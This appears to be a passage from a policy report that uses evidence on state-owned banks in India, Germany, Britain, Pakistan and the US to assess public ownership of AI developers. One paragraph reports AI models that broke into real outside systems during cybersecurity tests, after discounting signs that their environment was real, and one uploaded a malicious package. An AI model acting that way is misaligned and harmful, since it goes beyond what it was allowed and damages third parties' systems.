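The Indian evidence supports this hope only in part. State-owned banks were stricter with new customers than new private banks were, approving fewer of them and suffering fewer late payments. But they were also slow to use a cheap and effective safety check, and their loan officers avoided it when it would have limited their freedom. A slow AI developer could likewise take longer both to release a model and to adopt a better test for dangerous behaviour, especially one that might embarrass its senior staff.

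A publicly owned developer would probably change established practices slowly, including its safety practices, unless someone outside required the change. Its slowness would not restrain private rivals. If they kept releasing models at the same pace, the public developer would at best make only its own products safer, and ministers who saw it falling behind would have a reason to tell it to hurry.

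## Who holds a state-owned bank to account

India's state-owned banks hid many of their bad loans for years, until the Reserve Bank's inspectors made them report the true figures. The regulator, the banks' own boards and the investigators who police bank staff could all have acted sooner. Private banks face similar checks, and they also answer to shareholders who can sell and to lenders who can withdraw their money.

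### Investigating loan officers

Employees of India's state-owned banks count as public servants under the anti-corruption laws. The Central Vigilance Commission, a federal body that oversees corruption cases in the public sector, can in principle investigate any loan that goes bad. Bankers complained to Banerjee and colleagues that cases dragged on for years. An officer could miss a promotion or lose his post before he cleared his name. Officers also had little reason to take risks, because their pay did not depend on lending well and nobody penalised them for turning good borrowers away.

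The Commission denied that honest bankers had much to fear. It reported that of every 100 cases it saw, it recommended a major penalty in 28, a minor one in 32, and a warning or exoneration in 40. Those figures might still worry a loan officer, since the Commission recommended a penalty in most cases.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the cases discouraged lending, using monthly figures for 27 state-owned banks over 111 months and the Commission's published list of 87 officials charged with major frauds. After a case against one of its officers, a bank lent 3% to 5% less than usual, compared with the other state-owned banks, for up to 18 months, and the gap disappeared after about two years. Lending also fell in the months before the Commission announced a case, probably because colleagues already knew about the investigation. There was no such fall more than a year before the announcement,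 so the cases were not simply hitting banks that were already shrinking. We cannot tell from these figures whether the missing loans would have been good ones.

The loan files of one of the country's better state-owned banks show another kind of caution. Between 1997 and 1999, the bank left the borrower's credit limit unchanged in 64% of renewals. Prices were rising by at least 5% a year, so an unchanged limit bought less at each renewal, and in 73% of these cases the borrower's sales had grown. The bank's own rules would often have allowed a higher limit. Last year's limit might still have been right if officers knew their customers well, but they relied on it just as heavily for newer customers. Renewing a loan unchanged is the safest choice for an officer who fears an investigation, especially if somebody else approved the original loan. It also takes the least work, so the unchanged limits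 could reflect either fear or laziness.

Fear may also have affected who became a senior manager. In 2012–13, 77% of vigilance cases against bank managers involved people who handled credit, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Report of The Committee to Review Governance of Boards of Banks* (2014). Some concentration is natural, since corrupt bankers can make the most money from lending. But the committee, chaired by P. J. Nayak, who had run the private Axis Bank, reported a belief within the banks that people who had never handled credit had the easiest path to the top. If that was true, the banks were promoting managers with little experience of lending, their most important work.

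### How punishment can hide bad loans

Banerjee, Cole and Duflo showed in *Default and Punishment* (2009) that a penalty for bad loans can lead a loan officer to conceal them. In their model, the officer earns a small reward for lending and is penalized when a borrower defaults. If a borrower cannot repay, the officer can either report the default or evergreen the loan, which means lending the borrower more to keep it from defaulting.

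Suppose a firm borrowed 100 at 10% interest, its project failed, and it cannot repay the 110 it owes. The loan officer could lend it 220, half to repay the old loan and half to invest in a new project. If the new project succeeds, it produces 242, exactly enough to repay the 220 with interest. If its chance of success is 40%, the bank puts in another 110 of new money and gets back 97 on average, so it would do better to accept the first loss.

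The officer's best choice depends on the penalty. Suppose he expects a penalty of 10 for a default of any size. If he reports the loss, he receives the penalty now. If he hides it, he receives the penalty only if the second project fails, so his average penalty is 6. The table shows how his choice changes if the penalty rises with the size of the loan, and if investigators become twice as active. It leaves out his reward for lending.

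| Expected penalty for a default | Cost of reporting now | Average cost of hiding | Officer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, whatever the size of the loan | 10 | 6 | Hide |
| 10 for every 100 lent | 10 | 13.2 | Report |
| The same, but doubled this year only | 20 | 13.2 | Hide |
| The same, but doubled in both years | 20 | 26.4 | Report |

A brief crackdown can therefore make an officer hide a loss he would otherwise have reported, because the investigators may be gone by the next year.

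India's penalties seem to have risen little with the seriousness of the offence. The Commission published the punishments of 76 senior bank officials whose frauds probably involved very large sums. Of these, 46 had their pay cut, 21 lost their jobs and only one faced criminal charges. A single bad loan could lead to an investigation, which for a junior officer was itself much of the punishment.

To test the model, Banerjee, Cole and Duflo followed about 43,000 bank branches from 1991 to 2006. In a normal year, about one branch in 1,250 reported a suspected fraud. In the year after a discovery, the same branch's chance of another rose to about one in 40, so its officers had good reason to feel watched. Lending at a typical branch grew by 3.5% a quarter, but after a discovery it stopped growing almost at once. Within two years the branch had lent about 20% less than it otherwise would have,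 and the fraudulent loans were too small to explain the drop. The branch also moved its lending towards safer industries. Other branches of the same bank in the same town cut back briefly too, and other banks did not lend more to make up the difference.

The evidence on evergreening is weaker. Late loans jumped in the year of the discovery, dropped below normal the next year and rose again the year after. The model predicts this pattern, because officers would hide defaults while investigators were watching and some of the rescued firms would fail later. But the dip could be due to chance, or investigators may already have found the branch's worst loans, leaving fewer to go bad the next year. The second explanation doesn't account as easily for the later rise.

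Attempts to reassure bankers had little effect at first. In 1999 the Commission issued special guidance for banks, but lending after a discovery fell by almost exactly as much as it had before. In 2004 the government removed junior loan officers from the Commission's jurisdiction. Nayak's committee wanted investigators to bring criminal charges only if a banker had personally gained. Parliament moved in that direction in 2018, when it dropped the offence of obtaining a benefit for somebody else without a public interest. It also required investigators to seek official approval before looking into a public servant's decisions. The approval requirement protects honest officers, but it also gives the government a say in whether anyone investigates the staff of its own banks.

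Managers at private banks also evergreen loans, but for different reasons. The committee noted that much of their pay comes as share options, so they gain from hiding losses that would reduce profits and the share price. It recommended random checks on their loans. If the checks found serious evergreening, it wanted the bank to cancel the options of those responsible and take back their bonuses. It did not recommend an equivalent penalty for hiding losses at state-owned banks.

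### What the Reserve Bank cannot do

In February 2018, news broke of a fraud at Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state-owned bank, that may have involved $2 billion. Two jewellery groups were accused of colluding with bank employees to borrow from other lenders using faked guarantees, according to Euromoney's *Give the Reserve Bank the keys after PNB fraud*. Many people blamed the Reserve Bank of India for missing it.

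A month later Urjit Patel, then the Reserve Bank's governor, answered in *Banking regulatory powers should be ownership neutral* (Patel, 2018) that the law had left the regulator too weak. The Reserve Bank can remove a private bank's directors and managers, replace its whole board, force it to merge, withdraw its licence or start its liquidation. It can do none of this at a state-owned bank, which does not need a Reserve Bank licence.

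Patel thought the Reserve Bank should have more power over state-owned banks than over private ones, not less. The head of a private bank worries about whether investors will supply capital and whether the Reserve Bank will dismiss him. Investors worry much less about a state-owned bank because they expect the government to support it. Patel complained that heads of state-owned banks felt free to tell reporters that business would carry on as usual under the restrictions the Reserve Bank places on weak banks, because they knew the government decided how long they kept their jobs.

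He had an obvious reason to shift the blame, and the Reserve Bank did have some power over state-owned banks. In 2016 it had warned banks three times about the weakness behind the fraud, and Punjab National Bank had not acted. The Reserve Bank's asset quality review had already forced state-owned banks to admit their losses, using inspection powers that cover every bank. It also had representatives on their boards, and a deputy governor helped choose their top managers. But it could not remove the people responsible for what its inspectors found. It could do so at Yes Bank, a private bank, whose board it replaced in 2020.

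The government also acted as a second regulator. In July 2012 the finance ministry told banks to consider charging uniform rates on large deposits, and warned that it might treat departures as a breach of its instructions. Nayak's committee objected that this encouraged banks to fix prices at depositors' expense, while the Reserve Bank's policy was to let banks set their own rates. In 2017 the IMF and the World Bank saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in the Reserve Bank's supervision of state-owned banks. The Quint reported that the IMF also wanted Parliament to limit the government's extensive powers to override the Reserve Bank's decisions.

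The main gaps have remained since Patel's speech. He resigned in December 2018, citing personal reasons, after months of public dispute between the Reserve Bank and the government, partly over limits on lending by weak state-owned banks. In April 2019 the Supreme Court struck down a rule he had defended in the speech. It would have made evergreening much harder by requiring banks to send large defaulters to the bankruptcy courts if they could not agree on a solution within 180 days. The Reserve Bank issued a milder version that June. Mergers cut the number of state-owned banks from 27 to 12 by 2020, but the government arranged them. The IMF repeated its criticism of the Reserve Bank's limited powers in 2025.

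In October 2026 India's finance ministry asked a new committee to recommend structural, regulatory and legislative changes to the banking sector by April 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre Forms High-Level Banking Reform Panel Led By Former CVC Suresh Patel*. The chairman used to head the Central Vigilance Commission, and the members include a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, according to Biswas's *Govt forms 5-member committee of for banking sector reforms* (2026).

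### Who sits on the board

A board is supposed to question the managers before the regulator has to. Nayak's committee compared the papers and minutes of the boards of state-owned and private banks. Private banks' boards discussed three times as many financial reporting and compliance issues in detail. One state-owned bank's board gave its taxi-fare policy as much coverage as its policy on recovering bad loans. State-owned banks' boards even spent less time on financial services for the poor, although providing these was a main reason for nationalising the banks.

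Private boards did poorly too, with business strategy and risk making up only 6% of agenda items in both groups. Minutes also leave things out, and a board may discuss its worst problems off the record. The committee found that banks whose boards discussed risk more often had fewer bad loans, but warned that this did not prove causation.

It traced the weakness of state-owned banks' boards to the way the government filled them. The law listed eight categories of director, including a chartered accountant and representatives of the staff. The government chose the outside directors without consulting the bank's chairman, who usually also ran the bank. For the top jobs, finance ministry officials drew up a shortlist, interviews sometimes lasted less than five minutes, and a cabinet committee made the final decision. In 2012–13 the head of a state-owned bank earned 1.9 million rupees on average,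 compared with 32 million plus share options for the head of a new private bank.

Short terms also made it easier to leave losses for a successor. The committee cited a study by researchers at the Indian School of Business, which found that a state-owned bank's return on assets fell by 23% on average in the quarter when a new chief took over, because the bank set aside more money for bad loans. The new chief had good reason to report the losses right away, while people could still blame the old one.

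The government has adopted parts of the committee's advice. It created an advisory bureau in 2016 to recommend candidates for the top jobs and replaced it with a similar body in 2022, but ministers still make the appointments. The committee also wanted to scrap or redesign a list of 21 subjects that every board had to review, 12 of them at every meeting. Twelve years after the committee reported, the Reserve Bank trimmed board agendas from October 2026 to leave more time for strategy and risk, according to Jain (2026), in *RBI directs bank boards to sharpen strategic focus, effective Oct 2026*.

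Two columns published this autumn doubted that much had fundamentally changed. Business Standard's *Banking for Viksit Bharat* (2026) described the clean-up of bad loans as very costly and completed "with no accountability". Business Standard's *Public-sector banks need autonomy and professional governance to compete* (2026) argued that no institution guarantees that "phone banking", the Indian term for politicians calling banks to arrange loans, will not return. The bad-loan problem has eased since 2018, but the improvement may depend on the current government's restraint.

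### Competence on German boards

Germany offers a more direct test of whether it matters who sits on a bank's board, because large state-owned and private banks there did similar business and went through the same crisis. A German bank's supervisory board appoints and oversees its executives, and politicians hold many of the seats at state-owned banks. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, looked up the careers of 593 board members at the 29 largest banks, 13 of them state-owned. They scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, management and finance, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank.

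Private banks' boards had much more experience of management and finance than state-owned banks' boards. From the start of 2007 to September 2008, state-owned banks lost on average three times as much as private ones, after allowing for size. Banks whose boards knew less about finance lost more. Pay does not explain the state-owned banks' larger losses, since their executives earned only about 10% less, and banks that paid more tended to lose more.

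Competent people might prefer to join sound banks, so Hau and Thum used only the differences in board competence that came from the number of seats politicians filled, which a bank's losses in 2007 could not have influenced. Less competent boards were still linked to larger losses. This check works only if politicians cause losses solely by knowing little about finance, but they might also cause them by pushing a bank to expand. Some state-owned banks also took risks because they had borrowed heavily before their state guarantees ended and had to invest the money. The study clearly shows that state-owned banks had weaker boards and larger losses, but not how much of the loss better directors would have prevented.

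A 2009 law required the boards of German banks to have the knowledge to oversee them. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, scored the boards again for 2023, when 17 of the banks remained. Most had improved slightly, but the boards of state-owned banks still scored far below the others in management and finance. The supervisor had rejected very few board candidates since 2010. Most of the studies they reviewed from other countries also linked expert boards to better results, although a study of 40 Indian banks found no clear link with directors' education.

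Private ownership does not guarantee a competent board. Hau and colleagues pointed to Credit Suisse, a private Swiss bank that chose a drug company executive and an expert on self-driving cars as directors in 2015. The Swiss supervisor approved them, and the bank ran into a crisis in March 2023.

State-owned and private banks differ more sharply in what happens after they fail. WestLB, a German state-owned bank, nearly collapsed in 2003 after losing almost €4 billion, and its owners had to rescue it again in the crisis that began in 2007. A private bank with that record would have struggled to find new shareholders, though governments also rescued several private banks in the same crisis. Indian company law lets shareholders bring class actions and imposes severe penalties on directors who govern badly, but the laws that nationalised the country's banks contain no such penalties.

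State ownership also adds checks that private banks don't face. Citizens can make limited requests for documents from state-owned banks under India's Right to Information Act. The state auditor exposed the finance ministry's failure to enforce its own conditions on new capital, and Rajan wrote his account of the lending boom for a parliamentary committee. These checks revealed a great deal, but mostly after the money had been lost.

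### Who would report an AI developer's failures?

If a state-owned AI developer followed the same pattern, the government would in effect be regulating itself, and its safety agency might be able to inspect the developer but not remove anyone. Staff would also report fewer failures if they expected punishment whenever one became visible. Like evergreening a loan, hiding a safety problem gains time for the person who does it but may make the eventual damage larger.

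Private developers also have reasons to stay quiet, including the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, but some do disclose. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported a separate incident.

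One developer's disclosures help to identify who could press a developer to disclose, but they do not show that private firms are generally open, because nobody can count the incidents that companies have not disclosed. An organisation whose systems a model has entered may notice, complain in public and sue. Investors and customers can demand an explanation. A regulator or outside tester with no stake in the company loses nothing by publishing bad news, as the British report suggests.

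Under state ownership, some of this pressure would weaken. A minister who disclosed a failure would be exposing his own organisation, perhaps shortly before an election, and he could instead keep the failure secret on grounds of national security. Governments that owned polluting factories faced the same choice. Victims might also find it harder to sue, because the US federal government keeps its legal immunity for many decisions that involve policy judgement. In India, the finance ministry both controls the state-owned banks and issues rules to them. The Sanders bill would avoid part of this problem by giving the shares to a commission with some protection from the president, but Congress would fund the regulator while also hoping for the dividends.

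Auditors, opposition politicians and journalists would still press a public developer for disclosure, and it might have to answer questions that a private one could refuse. But they would struggle to know what to ask. India's auditor could trace the government's payments to banks because each one left a record in the government's accounts, whereas an incident during a safety test might leave a record only inside the laboratory.

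Much would therefore depend on whether staff reported problems themselves. The loan officer who expects a penalty of 10 for any default hides the loss because he has a 60% chance of being caught, so his expected penalty for hiding it is only 6. If investigators added a penalty of 7 for concealment, his expected penalty for hiding the loss would rise to 10.2, and he would report it. A law could treat an AI developer's staff the same way, with mild consequences for incidents they report promptly and much harsher ones for incidents they hide. It would work only if someone outside the developer had a reasonable chance of finding hidden incidents and the government were willing to apply the law to its own appointees.

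## Partial stakes, rescues and privatisations

Most of the plans for public ownership of AI developers would keep private shareholders alongside the state. Governments have created the same mixture in banking by buying shares in failing banks and selling part of the banks they already owned. Researchers can follow a single bank as the public share changes, which shows the effects of a partial stake more directly than comparing private banks with state-owned ones.

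### Who got American rescue money

In October 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Under its largest scheme, the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 banks by the end of 2009. It received preferred shares with almost no voting rights, which paid a fixed dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a set price, so that taxpayers would gain if a bank recovered. The scheme is the closest banking precedent for a small non-voting stake in an AI developer.

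A bank applied on a two-page form to its regulator, which passed promising applications to the Treasury. The government did not publish the list of applicants, so Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, reconstructed it from company filings, press releases and phone calls. They left out the eight very large banks that received money on the first day. Of the other 529 listed banks they could trace, 424 applied, and the government approved 337.

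Political connections helped banks get approval. The government approved 87.5% of applications from the best-connected quarter of banks and 74.1% from the least-connected quarter. After allowing for size and financial health, a bank with a director who had worked for the Treasury, Congress or a banking regulator was about 9 percentage points more likely to be approved. A bank based in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee was about 6 points more likely.

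After approval, the quarterly return on assets of the best-connected recipients fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the least connected, when the median bank earned about 0.5% a quarter. This suggests that connections did not help officials to make better choices, as they might have if regulators knew more about banks run by former colleagues. Connections that should not have mattered, such as donations to candidates who lost, had little effect on approval, so other differences between the banks probably do not fully explain why connections affected approval.

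The Treasury had no votes in the banks, and it restricted contact with lobbyists in January 2009, but there was favouritism in the choice of which banks to help. Politics may also have affected the banks' later lending. In *Political Borders and Bank Lending in Postcrisis America*, Chavaz and Rose compared areas on either side of congressional district borders. Banks that had received TARP money increased their mortgage and small business lending by 23% to 60% more inside their own representative's district than elsewhere. The gap was larger if the representative had supported TARP. Congress had no formal power over these loans, so either the politicians asked for them informally or the banks were returning a favour.

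### Higher capital ratios, riskier loans

The rescue was meant to make the banks safer. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2011), Duchin and Sosyura found that the recipients' average ratio of capital to assets, the usual measure of safety, rose from 9.9% to 10.9%, but that the banks also became more likely to fail. They approved riskier mortgages, lent a larger share to the weakest companies and moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities.

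Both findings can be true because capital rules mostly set the same requirement for all assets within a broad class. A bank can replace a safe mortgage with a risky one without needing more capital. Suppose a bank would lose 5 on every 100 of safe loans in a severe recession, and 15 on every 100 of risky ones. The state adds 1 of capital, which the bank uses to repay debt, and the bank then shifts 40 of its loans from safe to risky. Its losses in a severe recession would rise by 4, with only 1 more of capital to absorb them.

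| | Before the rescue | After the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Safe loans | 100 | 60 |
| Risky loans | 0 | 40 |
| Loss in a severe recession | 5 | 9 |
| Capital left afterwards | 4.9 | 1.9 |

An inspector who looked only at the first row would conclude that the bank had become safer. Stock market investors noticed the increase in risk. The recipients' average beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market, rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, but hardly changed at banks without rescue money.

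Banks that were approved for the money but never received it increased their risks by about as much as banks that did, so neither the cash nor any private instructions that came with it can be the main explanation. Approval itself seems to have persuaded bankers that the state would help them again.

The Treasury may also have picked banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura matched recipients with similar banks and used political connections to isolate the effect of approval. Using connections this way works only if they affect a bank's risks solely through the rescue, but connections might themselves encourage a bank to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura also found no increase in lending compared with similar banks, whereas Li (2013) agreed that politics influenced who got the money but concluded that it raised lending significantly.

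### Britain's arm's-length owner

In 2008 and 2009 the British government put £45.5 billion into the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), then one of the largest banks in the world, and ended up with voting rights and an 84% economic interest. It gave the shares to UK Financial Investments, a Treasury-owned company whose job was to protect the value of the investment for taxpayers and eventually sell it. The company was to stay out of daily management, including decisions on particular loans and on pay.

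State ownership did not make RBS reckless. By 2016 the bank had closed much of its investment arm and cut its assets from more than £2 trillion to about £0.8 trillion, partly under pressure from regulators and from the European Union, which set conditions for the rescue. No evidence has emerged that ministers steered its loans to friends, as politicians did in Pakistan.

But the rule did not keep politics out of larger decisions. In 2009 the Treasury agreed to insure RBS's worst assets in return for a promise of £25 billion in extra lending. Three years later the bank's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a share bonus of almost £1 million because MPs were preparing to vote on it. In July 2023 a later chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted discussing the politician Nigel Farage's account with a journalist. The board said it had full confidence in her, but ministers signalled serious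 concerns and she resigned within hours. By then the state held only about 39% of the bank, which had renamed itself NatWest.

The rule also did not protect customers. A review commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found that the RBS unit handling struggling small firms treated many of them badly between 2008 and 2013. An owner told to protect the value of its shares had little reason to look for mistreatment that might be profitable. An arm's-length owner of an AI developer could overlook safety problems in the same way unless its instructions explicitly covered safety.

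The government sold its last shares in May 2025. It had recovered about £35 billion, leaving a loss of £10.5 billion, or 23%, before interest on the money it had borrowed. Poor timing made the loss larger. The government had paid an average of 502p a share, and sold some at 330p in 2015 and more at 271p in 2018. By the time it finished selling, the price was above 500p. Letting RBS collapse would probably have cost far more than the government lost.

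Sixteen years is long for a temporary rescue, but not unusual. S&P Global's *Rescued European Banks* (2023) found that governments had fully left fewer than half of Europe's rescued banks 10 to 15 years after the rescues. Sweden rescued Nordbanken in 1992 and sold its last shares in the successor bank in 2013.

### When the state keeps a share

The evidence from sales is older and covers more countries. *Bank privatization in developing countries* (Clarke, Cull and Shirley, 2005) reviewed studies of bank sales and found that performance usually improved. It improved more when the government sold the whole bank, chose a single investor to run it and let foreign banks bid. Complete sales worked better in countries as different as Brazil and the former communist states of eastern Europe.

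*Bank privatization and performance*, by Beck, Cull and Jerome, found that nine privatised banks in Nigeria improved despite a poor business climate, but that minority government stakes hurt performance at many banks there. Uganda sold its dominant commercial bank outright to Stanbic, a South African bank. Profits rose afterwards, and *Bank privatization in Sub-Saharan Africa*, by Clarke, Cull and Fuchs, found no sign that the bank served fewer people.

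Boubakri, El Ghoul and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Privatization State Ownership and Bank Risk-Taking*, found across 45 countries that privatised banks took more risk than comparable listed banks that had not been privatised. Among the privatised banks, those in which the state kept a stake took more risk than those it had sold completely, and risk rose with the size of the stake. Good institutions and regulation weakened the effect, as in the cross-country studies of growth, while the global financial crisis strengthened it. Governments may find their riskiest banks hardest to sell, which could explain part of the pattern.

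Sales since that crisis have produced weaker results. Bertay, Calice and colleagues (*Recent Trends in Bank Privatization*, 2020) studied 70 countries and found that governments now sell more often but in smaller stakes, especially in China and India. Privatised banks lent more, but their profits did not reliably improve. Banks did better if the government had recapitalised them before the sale. The smaller stakes may explain the disappointing profits, since they usually leave the same people in charge.

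A government can have a sensible reason to keep some shares. A column in Business Recorder (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, argued that Pakistan kept minority stakes in three banks because it expected the banks to become more valuable under private managers. The government sold its remaining 41.5% of Habib Bank for about $1 billion in 2015. This shows that waiting can pay, but not how the banks would have performed if the state had sold all its shares at the start.

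### A Pakistani bank under new managers

Pakistan also provides the closest look at what changes inside a bank when the state gives up control. In 1991 it sold Muslim Commercial Bank, which was about a third the size of its average state-owned rival. Mian (2001), in *Three Essays in Governance and Banking*, used accounts from 1984 to 1997 to compare companies that depended on this bank with companies that depended on the three large banks that were still state-owned.

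After the sale, the annual earnings of the privatised bank's existing customers, as a share of their assets, rose by 1 to 2 percentage points relative to the other group. That was enough to move a company from the 40th to the 50th percentile. Almost all the gain came at smaller companies that had few other places to borrow and so had to listen to their bank. New customers earned about 4 points more than other companies of the same vintage, so the bank had also become better at choosing borrowers.

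The new managers required branch managers to visit factories unannounced at least twice a year and keep each borrower's risk rating up to date. Previously, a central office had assessed each company once a year. Mian thought the old system might have been reasonable for a state bank that could not reward its branch managers for good judgement and so could not rely on it.

This evidence comes from one bank, and the government passed over the two highest bidders before letting the third match the top price. Part of the rise in earnings may be money that companies had hidden from their bank. The bank's own profitability did not rise, which Mian attributed to its rapid expansion. He left out Allied Bank, which the state sold to the bank's employees at about the same time, because its management did not change.

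### India sells shares but keeps control

India has mostly done the opposite, listing its banks on the stock market while keeping control. The law requires the government to hold at least 51% of each nationalised bank. In 2007 the weakest state-owned banks could be identified by their falling share prices, but the falls did little to discipline them because minority shareholders could not replace the managers.

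IDBI Bank shows how hard it can be to go further. The Reserve Bank has classed it as private since 2019, although the government and the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation together hold about 95% of it. The cabinet approved a sale of control in May 2021, and the government invited offers for 60.7% of the shares in October 2022. The sale was still incomplete at the start of 2026, even though the bank had been profitable again for years. Politics has slowed other Indian sales too. Between 1990 and 2004, governments tended to delay selling state firms in regions where the ruling party faced strong competition.

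### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the American government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which it had already awarded the company in grants but not yet paid. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Omarova's *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*, an article on the design of public investment bodies, calls such stakes highly unusual for the United States in peacetime.

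The stake gave the government little control, but the contract included a warrant for another 5% of Intel, which the government can exercise only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant makes a sale of the factories more expensive for Intel's other shareholders. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign, so the government was putting pressure on the company before it owned any shares.

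The government's golden share in US Steel lets the president veto plant closures and some other decisions. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary reportedly threatened to use the veto. The golden share carries almost no equity, yet it changed the company's conduct within weeks, which the government's much larger stake in Intel has not visibly done.

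Trump was still only considering stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, so Intel remains the nearest American case.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

Mian's study also includes a model of how a regulator's firmness affects the care a bank takes. Suppose a bank lends 100 at 10% interest and can spend 2 on checks that raise the chance of repayment from 90% to 95%. If a default costs the bank the whole 100, the checks are worth 5% of 110, or 5.5, and the bank makes them. If a lenient regulator lets the bank pass on most of the loss and bear only 20, the checks are worth 5% of 30, or 1.5, and the bank skips them. Weak incentives have the same result even under a strict regulator, because managers who benefit from only a quarter of the bank's profits would value the checks at about 1.4.

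The model does not settle whether state ownership makes regulation firmer. Mian argued that a government struggles to regulate itself when politicians use state-owned banks, and that private owners have reputations to protect. But a state that owns a bank can give orders that it could not write into a rule.

The evidence is also mixed on whether regulators can discipline banks the state owns in whole or part. Under Indian law, the Reserve Bank could not dismiss the managers of state-owned banks. British regulators fined RBS £87.5 million in 2013 for rigging a benchmark interest rate and £56 million in 2014 for a computer failure that had locked customers out of their accounts. The state owned most of RBS at the time, so taxpayers bore most of each fine. Singapore's state holding company, Temasek, owns more than a quarter of DBS, the country's largest bank. In 2023, after repeated failures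 of the bank's digital services, the central bank barred DBS from buying new businesses for six months. Regulators with secure powers and some distance from ministers seem able to act against a firm the state partly owns.

The size of the stake still affects how much pressure they face. Suppose a new testing rule would cut the value of a $1 trillion developer by a tenth. A government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion on paper, less than a thousandth of annual US federal spending. With 50% it would lose $50 billion. If the Sanders fund paid out 5% a year and all its shares fell by a tenth, each American's payment would fall by about $100, which voters would notice.

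Even a small stake can attract political attention, however. Days after the Intel deal, Trump boasted that he had paid nothing for shares worth $11 billion. When Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel the following month, Intel's shares rose by more than a fifth. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had played no part in the investment, and competition regulators later cleared it. Nothing suggests that the government's stake influenced the regulators, but the same government gained from their decision, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the stake affected it.

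### How to design a public owner

Omarova argues that much of a public investor's success depends on its form, and that its designers must decide how it raises money, how it invests and who holds it to account. She compares Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Germany's national development bank and Singapore's Temasek, and proposes a National Investment Authority for the United States. She models it on the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which helped pay for the recovery from the Great Depression and for the Second World War.

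Norway's fund almost entirely avoids the conflict between owning and regulating. It invests only abroad and may hold no more than 10% of any company's voting shares, so Norwegian ministers seldom regulate the firms whose shares they own. A US government fund that held half of every large American AI developer would face the conflict directly. Singapore owns large stakes in domestic companies through Temasek and still regulates them, but the same party has governed since before independence, so its experience may not apply to a country where the governing party changes every few years.

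Omarova also argues that public investors can wait longer than private ones and bear risks that private investors refuse. Britain's sales of RBS shares at 330p and 271p suggest that governments are not always so patient. She wants the new authority to have more freedom from the annual budget fights in Congress, which limit what federal departments can do with their grants and loans. That freedom would make it harder for one Congress to steer the authority's investments, but would also remove one way for Congress to hold it to account.

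### Three sizes of stake in an AI developer

The TARP and Intel cases suggest that donating a 5% stake without votes would change little about how the developer is run. The developer could take more risks if lenders saw the stake as a promise of rescue, but the signal would be weaker than in 2008, when the Treasury was putting in money, not accepting a gift. Favouritism is the more likely problem. A company that gave shares to the government would resemble a politically connected bank and have a better chance than its rivals of winning contracts or permits. Most of that advantage would disappear if every large developer gave the same share, as OpenAI has proposed. The stake would probably weaken regulation only slightly, and mainly because politicians like to take credit for a rising share price.

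If the state held half the shares, with votes, the developer's conduct would probably change, because the state could block decisions and name directors. The studies of part-privatised banks suggest that the developer would also take more risks than a private one, though strong American institutions should limit the increase. At RBS, politicians intervened over pay, lending and scandals, which voters could see, but they would be less likely to intervene over a skipped safety test. A regulator would face pressure to be lenient with the developer, even if an independent commission held the shares, as the Sanders bill proposes.

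With a majority stake, the state could replace the chief executive and order more testing or a slower release without passing a law. RBS became smaller and less risky under a majority state owner that wanted this, while India's state-owned banks kept lending badly because their majority owner tolerated it. Private minority shareholders would offer little protection, since the Indian banks had them too. The risk of lenient regulation would be greatest with a majority stake, and the strongest safeguard suggested by the banking evidence is a regulator that ministers cannot overrule and that can dismiss the developer's managers as well as inspect their work.

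## How far findings about banks carry over to AI developers

All the forecasts so far about a publicly owned AI developer use the same argument from banking, which has four steps:

1. State ownership changed how banks behaved. State-owned banks lent more to groups the government favoured, had more bad loans and lent more before elections.
2. These changes had three main causes. Managers had weak incentives, politicians used the banks for their own ends, and the state covered the losses.
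3. The same causes would act on a publicly owned AI developer.
4. Similar effects would therefore follow.

The claims about banks are well supported, although the effects were smaller in rich democracies and some old private banks in India were as slow as the state-owned ones. Nobody has tested whether the same causes would affect a frontier AI developer, so we can only judge by comparing the two kinds of firm. Even a cause that affects both could affect them differently, because AI developers make something very different from loans.

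### Few products and hidden failures

A large bank makes hundreds of thousands of loans a year, so carelessness shows up in its averages, whereas an AI developer releases only a handful of major models. Suppose a careful organisation has a 2% chance of a serious failure each time it makes a loan or releases a model, and a careless one has a 4% chance. If each makes 10,000 loans, the careful one will have about 200 failures and the careless one about 400, a difference an auditor would notice. If each releases 50 models over ten years, the careful one can expect one failure and the careless one two, and there is about a 39% chance that the careful one will have at least as many failures as the careless one.

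Parliament therefore could not judge a state-owned developer by its accident record, although it could eventually judge India's banks by their bad loans. It would have to examine how the developer made its decisions, which strengthens the forecast of weak accountability. The forecast of political favours is weaker for major releases, because journalists and opposition politicians can watch one model more closely than 10,000 loans. That forecast remains strong for computing time, which a developer would hand out in many small decisions.

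Bad loans can also take years to go wrong, although the losses must eventually show up in the accounts. Some AI failures appear within days, because users try things that the developer did not foresee. A minister who had rushed the release would still be in office to take the blame, so ministers should be less tempted to hurry out a product before an election than to hurry out loans.

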